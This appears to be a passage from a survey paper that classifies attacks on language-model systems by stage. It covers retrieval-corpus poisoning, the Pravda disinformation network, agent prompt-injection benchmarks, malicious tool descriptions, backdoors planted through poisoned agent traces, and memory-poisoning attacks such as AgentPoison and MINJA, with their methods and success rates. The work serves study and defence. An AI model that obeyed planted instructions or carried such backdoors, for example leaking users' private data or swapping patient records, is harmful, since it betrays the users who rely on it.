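The strongest reason to call this poisoning is that the attacker corrupts a lasting store before users ask their questions and doesn't have to be present when they do. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* defines the attack as malicious content that is inserted before retrieval and can persist across questions and sessions. The Phantom attack also behaves like a backdoor, since the system works normally until the trigger appears.

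The argument for calling it a deployment attack is that no training takes place. The attack works on an unmodified model from a trustworthy company, takes effect as soon as the software has indexed the poisoned document, and stops when the document is deleted. Zou and colleagues themselves distinguish their attack from data poisoning because it doesn't alter the training data of either the language model or the encoder. An attacker who corrupted the encoder's training data could also push false passages up the rankings, but that would be a training attack. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences, uses the compromise term "retrieval-stage poisoning" and notes that the attacker needs access only to the corpus.

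If a company replaces its language model, a backdoor in the old weights disappears, but a false document in the archive remains and may cause the new model to give wrong answers too. Clearing out the archive removes the false document but leaves the backdoor in place. The two attacks can produce the same wrong answer, but they change different parts of the system, so each needs its own repair.

Poisoning a retrieval corpus is more accurately called a deployment attack than a training attack, because it never changes the model's weights. That label doesn't show that the attack persists, whereas classifying the attack by what it alters (stored text) does. Someone who plants a poisoned document while a company is still building its archive has technically acted before deployment, but the document works in exactly the same way as one added a year later.

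Deleting poisoned text can also be difficult. A company can delete a file from its own archive, but a chatbot that searches the web draws on a corpus that nobody controls. If the chatbot's operator blocks a site, the attacker can post the same text on another.

### How published lists file it

The March 2025 NIST taxonomy classifies "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection, and therefore as a deployment-stage attack, with PoisonedRAG and Phantom as examples. The prompt injection category fits Phantom well because a Phantom document contains a command.

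The label "prompt injection" fits PoisonedRAG badly because the passage about Tim Cook contains no instructions. It is a false statement placed in text that the model uses as a source of facts, so a model that separated data from instructions perfectly would still repeat it. Zou and colleagues make the same distinction, describing prompt injection as an attack through instructions and PoisonedRAG as an attack through false knowledge.

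NIST's suggested defences against indirect prompt injection include filtering instructions out of third-party text and telling the model to ignore any that remain. Neither defence would remove a false income figure. A planted document can do damage even if the model ignores it, because it may have displaced a genuine one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this displacement without testing whether a model obeys instructions.

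Other lists don't require a choice between the two stages. Natanzi and Tang's list has a retrieval and memory stage that covers both poisoned archives and text that resembles a prompt. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval, separates corpus poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection by mechanism, and calls documents that respond to a trigger "test-time" backdoors. A team using OWASP's top ten for language model applications could reasonably report one planted document under more than one entry, and in MITRE ATLAS the same document could serve several of the attacker's aims.

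### The Pravda network

In these experiments, the researchers knew where the false text was because they had put it there. Someone who sees only a chatbot's answer has to infer where the false text was, which can be difficult, as the Pravda network shows.

The network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported on it in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

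NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce propaganda. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.22 per cent corrected it and the rest did neither.

Many people took this as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza's report was headlined *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), and Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* said the network's articles had become part of the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard itself referred to "retrieved data" in its first sentence and to training data further down. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the British think tank Demos uses the term "RAG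 poisoning" for planting false stories on plausible websites so that chatbots find them.

Some of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly came from retrieval rather than training. Four chatbots said that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and one of them cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, and a developer is unlikely to have collected that article, trained a model on it and released the model within two weeks.

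For most of the false answers, there is less evidence of where the claim came from. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda article containing one, and some of those 56 corrected the claim. At least 95 of the false answers therefore had no such link. Their claims might have come from the model's weights, another website, a Pravda page that the chatbot read but didn't cite (two of the ten chatbots never cite sources), or the wording of the question.

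A later NewsGuard audit offers a rough before-and-after comparison. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero as chatbots began searching the web for current events. This suggests that retrieval caused much of the rise in false claims, although the models also changed during that year. If every answer was either false, a refusal or a correction, the share of corrections rose too, from about 51 to 65 per cent, so web access seems to have increased both false and accurate answers.

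### Grooming or a data void?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned whether the Pravda network had groomed LLMs. A data void is a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so unreliable ones dominate the search results. They argue that a chatbot searching for such a topic repeats Pravda's claims because it finds little else.

In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from five prompts that NewsGuard had used, and 20 came from five prompts about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked, produced none.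 Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

Differences in method partly explain the gap between 5 and 33 per cent. NewsGuard counted an answer as false even if it came with a warning, and a third of its prompts imitated a user who wanted propaganda. NewsGuard defends such prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, arguing that real users behave that way. Alyukov and colleagues object that nobody can repeat the audit exactly because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts. Their own test was small, and they describe it as preliminary.

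Their evidence explains the citations well but can't rule out that some falsehoods were learned in training. A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, but a chatbot repeating a claim stored in its weights would have no link to give. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the origin of the other 17 is unclear. The concentration on obscure topics doesn't rule out training either, because poisoned training data may also work best on subjects that clean data rarely mentions, for the same reason that a few hundred documents can teach a model a rare trigger.

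A data void and a deliberate attack can also occur together. Propagandists can look for subjects that nobody else covers, or they can invent an event, which creates a void because honest outlets don't report things that haven't happened. The search results then contain almost nothing genuine, as they did for Zou and colleagues' attacker.

NPR's tests fit this pattern. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking six chatbots with web access 30 questions about recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots corrected the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the suggestion that Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

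GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects without mainstream coverage, such as the supposed Russian capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. That figure includes answers that attributed the claim or cast doubt on it, which made up 60 per cent of Claude's repetitions and 20 per cent of Mistral's. Mistral's eight answers to the question about Volnoye ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

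### Telling a trained-in falsehood from a retrieved one

The most direct test is to ask the same question with and without web access. Other tests help when that isn't possible, though each can mislead.

| Test | Points to retrieval | Points to the weights | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The claim disappears | The claim remains | A model may agree with a leading question about something it has never read |
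| Ask about a claim newer than the training data | The model repeats it | (Cannot apply) | Outsiders may not know how recent the training data is |
| Block or alter the page | The answer changes | The answer stays the same | Other pages may contain the same claim |
| Search the training data | The claim is absent | The claim is present | Most developers keep the data private, and presence alone doesn't prove influence |

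Citations are weaker evidence than any of these. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways in its tests, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer the sources from the text of the answers. NPR cites research in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the sources the summaries cited. The operator can avoid the problem by logging the passages that entered the context, but outsiders seldom see those logs.

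GDI also tried excluding 191 sites from search. Those sites appeared in the results for one of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without the exclusions. The number of answers that agreed with the false claims barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. This might mean the falsehoods were in the weights, but unlisted sites could have supplied the same claims, and 34 answers are too few to detect a modest effect.

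A good test would also include claims that the researchers had just made up and never published. If a chatbot agrees with those as often as with the Pravda claims, the result comes from the wording of the questions rather than from the training data or the search results.

The same web page can also reach a model through both training and retrieval. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and chatbots search it for answers. Training may also affect whether a model relies on what it retrieves. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots may handle false claims much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles.

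To separate the effect of training on the false articles from the effect of retrieving them, researchers would need two versions of a model, one trained on the articles and one not, and would test each with and without the articles in its search results. A laboratory could do this on a small scale with an open model such as Olmo 3. If the false answer became common only when the articles were in both the training data and the search results, it could not be traced to a single stage.

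## Which stages do tools and actions add?

An agent can send emails or move money as well as answer questions. Many taxonomies put attacks on all of these activities under deployment or inference. But outsiders can get text into an agent's context at several points in a single task, and the harm may come many steps later.

### Paying a bill

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on simulated office and personal tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The table breaks a task like this into steps.

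| Step | What happens | Outsiders who might have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| Load the tools | The application puts a description of each tool in the context, with its name, what it does and what inputs it needs | The publisher of a third-party tool |
| Take the request | The user asks the agent to pay the bill | The author of anything the user pastes in |
| Plan | The model works out that it must open the file and then make a transfer | Anyone whose text got into saved notes that the agent consults |
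| Pick a tool | The model requests the file, and ordinary software fetches it | Nobody directly |
| Read the return | The text of the bill joins the context | The sender of the bill |
| Act | The model requests a transfer, using the account number and amount on the bill | Nobody directly |
| Read the result | The bank's response joins the context, and the model decides whether to try again or finish | The payment service, or a payee whose name appears in the response |

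A dishonest sender could add text to the bill telling the model to transfer the user's savings to another account, which would be an indirect prompt injection. The sender could also print a false account number without adding any instruction. Either way, the model writes the transfer request, so the sender can influence that request only through text the model has already read.

### When outputs become inputs

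A spam filter's verdict on one email doesn't change the next email it receives. An agent's actions do affect what it reads next. Let *c*<sub>*t*</sub> be the context at step *t*, *M* the model, and *E* the environment, meaning the tools and everything they can read or change. Each step then works like this:

*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = *M*(*c*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*o*<sub>*t*</sub> = *E*(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*c*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *c*<sub>*t*</sub> followed by *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and *o*<sub>*t*</sub>

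The model chooses an action, the environment gives a tool return, and both join the context for the next step. A hostile instruction in the second tool return can change the third action, which changes the third return, and so on. AgentDojo tasks can need as many as 18 tool calls. A lifecycle drawn as a line from training to input to output does not show that outputs can become inputs again.

The instruction can take effect later. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it could tell the agent to wait until the user asks for something that requires the tools the attack needs. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that delay an action until the user says a common word such as "thanks".

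One agent's output can also be another agent's input. Brodt and colleagues give the example of Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated on email assistants in 2024. Instructions in a hostile email made the assistant that read it copy them into the emails it sent, which then reached other people's assistants. Each of those emails resulted from an attack on the sender's assistant and began an attack on the recipient's.

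### The early benchmarks

AgentDojo has four environments: office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gave 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. A program checks the outcome, such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

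The best attack presented the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent had to deal with first. It worked in 47.7 per cent of cases on OpenAI's GPT-4o when the message correctly named the user and the model. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23 per cent. The rate was 92 per cent in the Slack environment, where attackers controlled a large share of what the tools returned. The rate was zero for a goal that required two unrelated actions, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal details to someone else.

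More capable models were often easier to attack in these tests. A weak model may try to follow an injected instruction but fail to carry it out, so a low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model is resistant. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary request to see whether the agent can do it.

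In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared attacks at different steps of an agent's work. They built ten agents for jobs such as investment and online retail, and ran them on 13 models. The table shows the average attack success rates.

| Where the attacker writes | Average success |
|---|---|
| The user's message | 72.7% |
| A tool return | 27.6% |
| Stored plans from earlier tasks | 7.9% |
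| Example plans in the system prompt, with a trigger in the user's message | 42.1% |
| The user's message, a tool return and stored plans together | 84.3% |

All five attacks happen while the system is in use and have the same aim, but their success rates differ by a factor of more than ten. A label such as "inference-time attack" doesn't show this difference.

The figures have two weaknesses. First, in every attack, the attacker had already added a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, and the attack succeeded if the agent used it. The 27.6 per cent is therefore the success rate of a hostile tool return combined with a malicious tool. Second, many of the agents performed poorly even when they were not attacked. Without an attack, the agents completed an average of 29 per cent of their tasks, and one model completed none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed all of them, and 60 per cent of the attacks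 through tool returns succeeded against it.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks can become outdated. CAISI tested an agent running on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's office environment, where the strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on the others. The best one worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other three environments.

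CAISI also repeated attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each. Average success rose from 57 per cent on one attempt to 80 per cent over all 25. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance on each attempt, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some must have failed nearly every time. An average can therefore hide success rates that range from near zero to near 100 per cent.

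### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the final answer, which is often all the user reads.

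The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capable models appeared at both ends of the range, so the link between capability and vulnerability that Debenedetti and colleagues had seen was much less clear.

These much lower rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the competition counted every attempt, including failed experiments, whereas AgentDojo counted cases in which a finished attack worked. A rate of 0.5 per cent still means one success in every 200 attempts, and successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts. However, contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually wouldn't have.

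CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses therefore has a reason to practise on the most resistant one.

The models in the competition date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer generations, so the rates can't be read as current. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition with new models and scenarios.

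Newer tests also use more realistic tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on checking an agent's actions before they run, uses the AgentDyn benchmark, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. For example, a programming agent may need to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool return would resist injections well but fail at such a task.

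### Tool descriptions, and tools that change

An agent reads a tool's description before it uses the tool. Suppose a company adds a weather tool whose description includes an instruction to copy the user's emails to an outside address. The agent might follow that instruction during a task that has nothing to do with the weather, because the description is in its context whether or not it calls the tool. By contrast, an attack through a tool return works only if the agent calls a tool that returns the hostile text.

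The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, has made outside tools easier to add. It lets an application connect to programs called servers, each of which offers a set of tools. Each server supplies its tools' descriptions, so whoever runs it writes part of the agent's context. Natanzi and Tang count MCP servers among the ways an attacker can get in through the supply chain.

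Brodt and colleagues list two cases from 2025 that involve MCP. In one, a malicious MCP server extracted users' conversations. In the other, the attacker's text arrived in a Slack or GitHub message, and the programming assistant Cursor then ran the attacker's code through MCP. Vetting the tool's publisher would help only with the first case, because in the second the attacker controlled only a message.

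A tool can also change after the user has approved it. Whoever runs the tool's server can rewrite its description or replace its code. An application that stored a hash of the original description could detect a rewrite, but it couldn't detect new code on a remote server. Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of job. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, signatures and hashes make a skill's origin and history clearer but don't establish that it behaves safely.

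Such changes complicate classification by stage. If the hostile sentence is in the description at installation, the attack enters during distribution, but if the publisher adds it a month later, the attack enters during use. The sentence occupies the same place in the context and can do the same harm in both cases. The date matters mainly because a review at installation can catch the sentence only if it is already there.

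### Poisoning what an agent learns from

Developers often train agents on traces, which are records of what another agent saw and did at each step. *Malice in Agentland* compares three ways to corrupt this process. An attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a base model that already has a backdoor, or poison the environment where the traces are collected. The researchers tested each on customer-service and web-browsing tasks. The backdoored agents sent private information to the attacker's server, yet they did about as well at their ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

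The attack's success rate rose sharply once the number of poisoned traces passed a threshold. In a dataset of about 4,000 customer-service traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 gave a success rate of 1 per cent, but 100 gave 97 per cent. In the web dataset of about 45,000 examples, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 225 poisoned examples, and 454 gave a success rate of 99 per cent.

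An attacker can poison the environment without access to the dataset. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page or a tool return, and a stronger "teacher" agent reads it while collecting traces. If the teacher obeys, the trace recording this becomes training data for a smaller "student" model. The web traces also had to pass two automatic checks, one that inferred each trace's goal and one that scored its quality.

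| Student's obedience to the planted instruction | Customer service | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| After fine-tuning on the collected traces | 100% | 92% |
| Poisoned share of the traces | 5% | 2.3% |

The researchers used the same instruction in training and testing, so the result shows that training can make a model far more likely to obey a particular injection, but not that it creates a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger. Fine-tuning also nearly doubled the student's success at ordinary customer-service tasks, and more competent agents can be easier to hijack. A student trained only on clean traces would have been a better comparison, although greater competence alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 17 to 100 per cent.

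Further training didn't necessarily remove the attack. In a separate test, the researchers used reinforcement learning on clean tasks to retrain a customer-service agent that had been trained on directly poisoned traces. Its success rate on those tasks rose by about ten percentage points, but the attack still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The training rewarded the agent only for finishing the task, which it could do while leaking the customer's details.

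Environment poisoning belongs to two stages because it affects two models. The planted instruction is an ordinary prompt injection against the teacher, which is already in use, and an attack on the student's training data. Anyone who publishes a hostile web page could carry out both attacks without knowing that the visitor was collecting traces.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks that now resemble malware. They call such attacks "promptware" and divide them into seven steps, adapted from the kill chains that security teams use for ordinary intrusions:

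1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks for files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond one run, for example in a mailbox or in the assistant's saved memories.
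5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the agent steals data, spends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Attackers can skip or combine steps. Morris II used five of the seven, leaving out reconnaissance and command and control.

The researchers applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from between February 2023 and January 2026. At least 21 of these covered four or more steps according to the abstract, but the introduction puts the figure at at least 15. The paper's list of incidents supports the higher figure. The 2023 attacks covered only two or three steps, and several later ones covered five.

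That trend partly reflects changes in the products, since an attack can't persist in an assistant's memory until the assistant has one. The list is also a selection of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so it is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

None of the seven steps is a stage in the system's lifecycle. When an assistant reads a Morris II email, initial access and privilege escalation can happen in the same model run, because the same text causes both. Persistence describes where the attacker's text ends up, so it belongs with the altered state. A backdoor in the weights also persists, although it got there during training. Lateral movement describes a connection between systems, each with its own lifecycle.

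The kill chain is useful for a different purpose, tracking how far an intruder has got. Two companies might both find a hostile instruction in an employee's inbox. If only one company's assistant has read the instruction, the attack has entered only that assistant, even though both companies are running finished models.

### Is execution a stage of attack?

Natanzi and Tang make tool and agent execution one of their eight stages, and T Y and Nath treat tool execution as part of an agent's architecture. In the example of the bill, the attack enters when the agent reads the bill, and the harm appears at execution, when the agent transfers the money.

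Natanzi and Tang call the most dangerous pattern in these attacks a "confused deputy". The user gives the agent authority to act, and the attacker uses text to persuade the agent to use that authority for the attacker. If the agent has no payment tool, the same text may produce nothing worse than a strange answer. CAISI's five attacker goals also varied in severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

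An action can also introduce an attack. When an agent calls a tool run by an attacker, the attacker sees the request and can tailor the reply to it. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a page on GitHub. Each fetch was an effect of the original attack and also brought in the next commands.

Execution can also activate an attack planted at a much earlier stage. *Agents of Chaos* describes models, adapters and skills that lie dormant until the agent reaches a particular point in its use of tools. Hu and colleagues used pretraining to give agents a backdoor of this kind, which an ordinary file path could trigger in the middle of a task.

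A tool's own code can also do the damage. A weather service might secretly sell the locations people ask about, even though the model called the right tool with the right input. This attack changes neither the model's weights nor any text the model reads, so it is an ordinary software attack that happens to involve an agent.

"Execution" is therefore too broad to serve as a stage of entry. An attack can enter when the system loads a tool's description or when it reads what the tool returns, and these can be recorded separately.

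| Attack | Stage of entry | Altered state | Stage of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tool description, present at installation | Distribution | Stored text | Use, in any task that loads the tool |
| Hostile description added after approval | Use | Stored text | Use, once the application reloads the description |
| Instruction in a tool return | Use | Only the current context | Use, later in the same task |
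| Instruction that a teacher agent obeys while collecting traces | Use of the teacher, which is data collection for the student | The student's weights | Use of the student |
| Email worm | Use | Stored text in mailboxes | Use, by the first assistant and then by others |

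## When does deployment become training?

The teacher agents in *Malice in Agentland* read a hostile page while in use, and the record of what they did became training data for another model. Many products now similarly save material from one conversation and use it in their own later ones, either as text or as a change to the weights. Which of the two they use largely determines how many people an attack reaches and how hard the attack is to undo.

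### How an agent remembers

Because an agent's context is small and temporary, developers often add a memory system. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe how such systems work as a cycle. Let *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> be the contents of the memory after the previous session and *x*<sub>*t*</sub> the user's new request. Then

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = *ρ*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

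*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *τ*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Before the session, a retrieval procedure *ρ* picks the memories *c*<sub>*t*</sub> that seem relevant, and the software puts them in the context with the request. After the session, an update procedure *U* uses the session record *τ*<sub>*t*</sub>, including tool returns, to add to or rewrite the memory. It might save the whole record, have a language model extract a few facts, or merge the new material with older notes.

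Suppose an email falsely says that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. If the agent has memory, the attacker may only need to get the text into *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> once, because the agent might save the instruction as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

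Early attacks assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three agents that look up stored examples or passages before acting. It added 20 poisoned records to the 23,000 saved experiences of a driving agent, 4 to the 10,000 Wikipedia passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 to the 700 saved experiences of an agent that handled health records. Each poisoned record contained a trigger and an example of the wrong action, such as stopping the car suddenly.

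These agents retrieve records by comparing embeddings. The researchers therefore looked for a trigger that would move any request containing it into a region of its own, away from ordinary requests and close to the poisoned records. For a candidate trigger *t*, let *D*(*t*) be the average distance between triggered requests and the clusters of ordinary ones, and let *S*(*t*) be the average distance between triggered requests and their own centre. The search minimises

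*λS*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *λ* sets the balance between the two aims. It also favours triggers that read naturally and produce the wrong action.

In 81.2 per cent of tests with the trigger, the agent retrieved only poisoned records. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6 per cent. The abstract gives a success rate above 80 per cent, which matches the retrieval figure. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1 per cent on average. However, the attacker needs both access to the memory and the trigger to appear in the user's request, which is hard to arrange when the user is somebody else.

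Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. In the medical version, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that leads the agent to look up patient B instead. The agent saves the request and its reasoning as an example of a completed task. Over several requests, the attacker shortens the explanation until the saved request looks normal, but the saved reasoning still swaps the patients. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and repeats the swap.

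This is a causative attack in which the agent itself wrote the poisoned examples that appear in its prompt. Across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, 98.2 per cent of the attacker's requests produced a poisoned record, and 76.8 per cent of the victims' later requests led to the result the attacker wanted.

### Memories that already contain something

MINJA's success can depend on what else is in the memory. On one medical dataset, Dong and colleagues found that it fell from 68.9 per cent with 25 ordinary requests from other users to 31.1 per cent with 100. On another medical dataset and in the shopping agent, it stayed above 80 per cent.

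*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medical attack on two smaller models. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.7 per cent and zero.

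That was a much weaker version of the attack. The researchers used one pair of patients and two attack requests per trial, compared with 15 in the original. Their agent also retrieved records with similar spelling instead of similar embeddings. The ordinary requests in Dong and colleagues' test were also about other patients. Genuine records about the same subject may therefore protect an agent better than a large memory does.

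This might also explain an apparently conflicting result. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes attacks on the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw whose success in later sessions did not consistently fall after up to five harmless tasks. Those tasks were questions about outside material, so they may have added nothing that competed with the planted rule.

Some earlier attacks also relied on unrealistic memory systems. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one attack through web pages worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it.

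Yang and colleagues tested a more realistic case. The attacker added text to one tool return, usually in the first session, and did nothing more. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, then continued with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

| Memory system | What it retrieves | Plain text | Optimised text | Memory with earlier conversations |
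|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | Relations between people and things | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | Layered memory, with a core that is always present | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Another model produced the optimised text by repeatedly rewriting the attack to suit each memory system. The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable with the others, because the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from all four areas. These figures also count whole runs. The agent obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3 per cent of individual later tasks when the memory held earlier conversations.

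Getting the text saved was seldom the attacker's main obstacle. Four of the five systems saved it in some form in more than 95 per cent of runs. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word but later retrieved facts that did not include it. Letta saved the text in 96 per cent of the runs with earlier conversations, yet retrieved it for only 8 per cent of later tasks and never acted on it.

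*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a similar gap between saving a memory and acting on it. In tests on deployed assistants, ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the researchers' chosen memory in 24 of 25 cases. In separate tests of the whole attack, planted memories meant to change the model's answers succeeded 41 to 74 per cent of the time when the later request was closely related to the memory, and at most 1 per cent when it wasn't. Memories meant to change an agent's actions succeeded 3 to 66 per cent of the time when the request was closely related, and 0 to 5 per cent when it wasn't.

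### Cleaning a memory

A memory attack happens during use and changes stored text. The direct victim is one user if the memory is private, but can be anyone whose request resembles the poisoned records if the memory is shared, as MINJA requires. Shared document collections carry the same risk, but an agent's memory differs because the agent keeps writing to it.

That makes the memory harder to clean, because the poison can spread. If an agent obeys a planted note, the record of that session may also contain the attacker's instruction, and the memory system may save it as a new note. With A-MEM and the optimised text, 13 per cent of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only these later copies. Another 50 per cent retrieved both a copy and the original, so deleting the original note would not have cleaned the memory.

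Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. The usual method was a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company.

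All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Anyone can add such a button to a website with freely available software. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported problems in its own Copilot.

The assistant receives the planted request as the user's own message, although a stranger wrote it. A rule that gives users more authority than web pages would therefore not stop it. The user can delete the memory in the assistant's settings, but only if they know to look for it.

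### Ratings that change the model for everyone

When a provider trains a model on its users' conversations, those conversations affect the weights and so the responses all other users get. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but published little about how Tay learned. Some of the offensive messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests.

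*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could poison a language model through ratings. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers, but can't write the answers. To teach the model about an invented animal, the attacker tells it to say at random either that the animal exists or that it doesn't, then gives a thumbs-up when it says that the animal exists.

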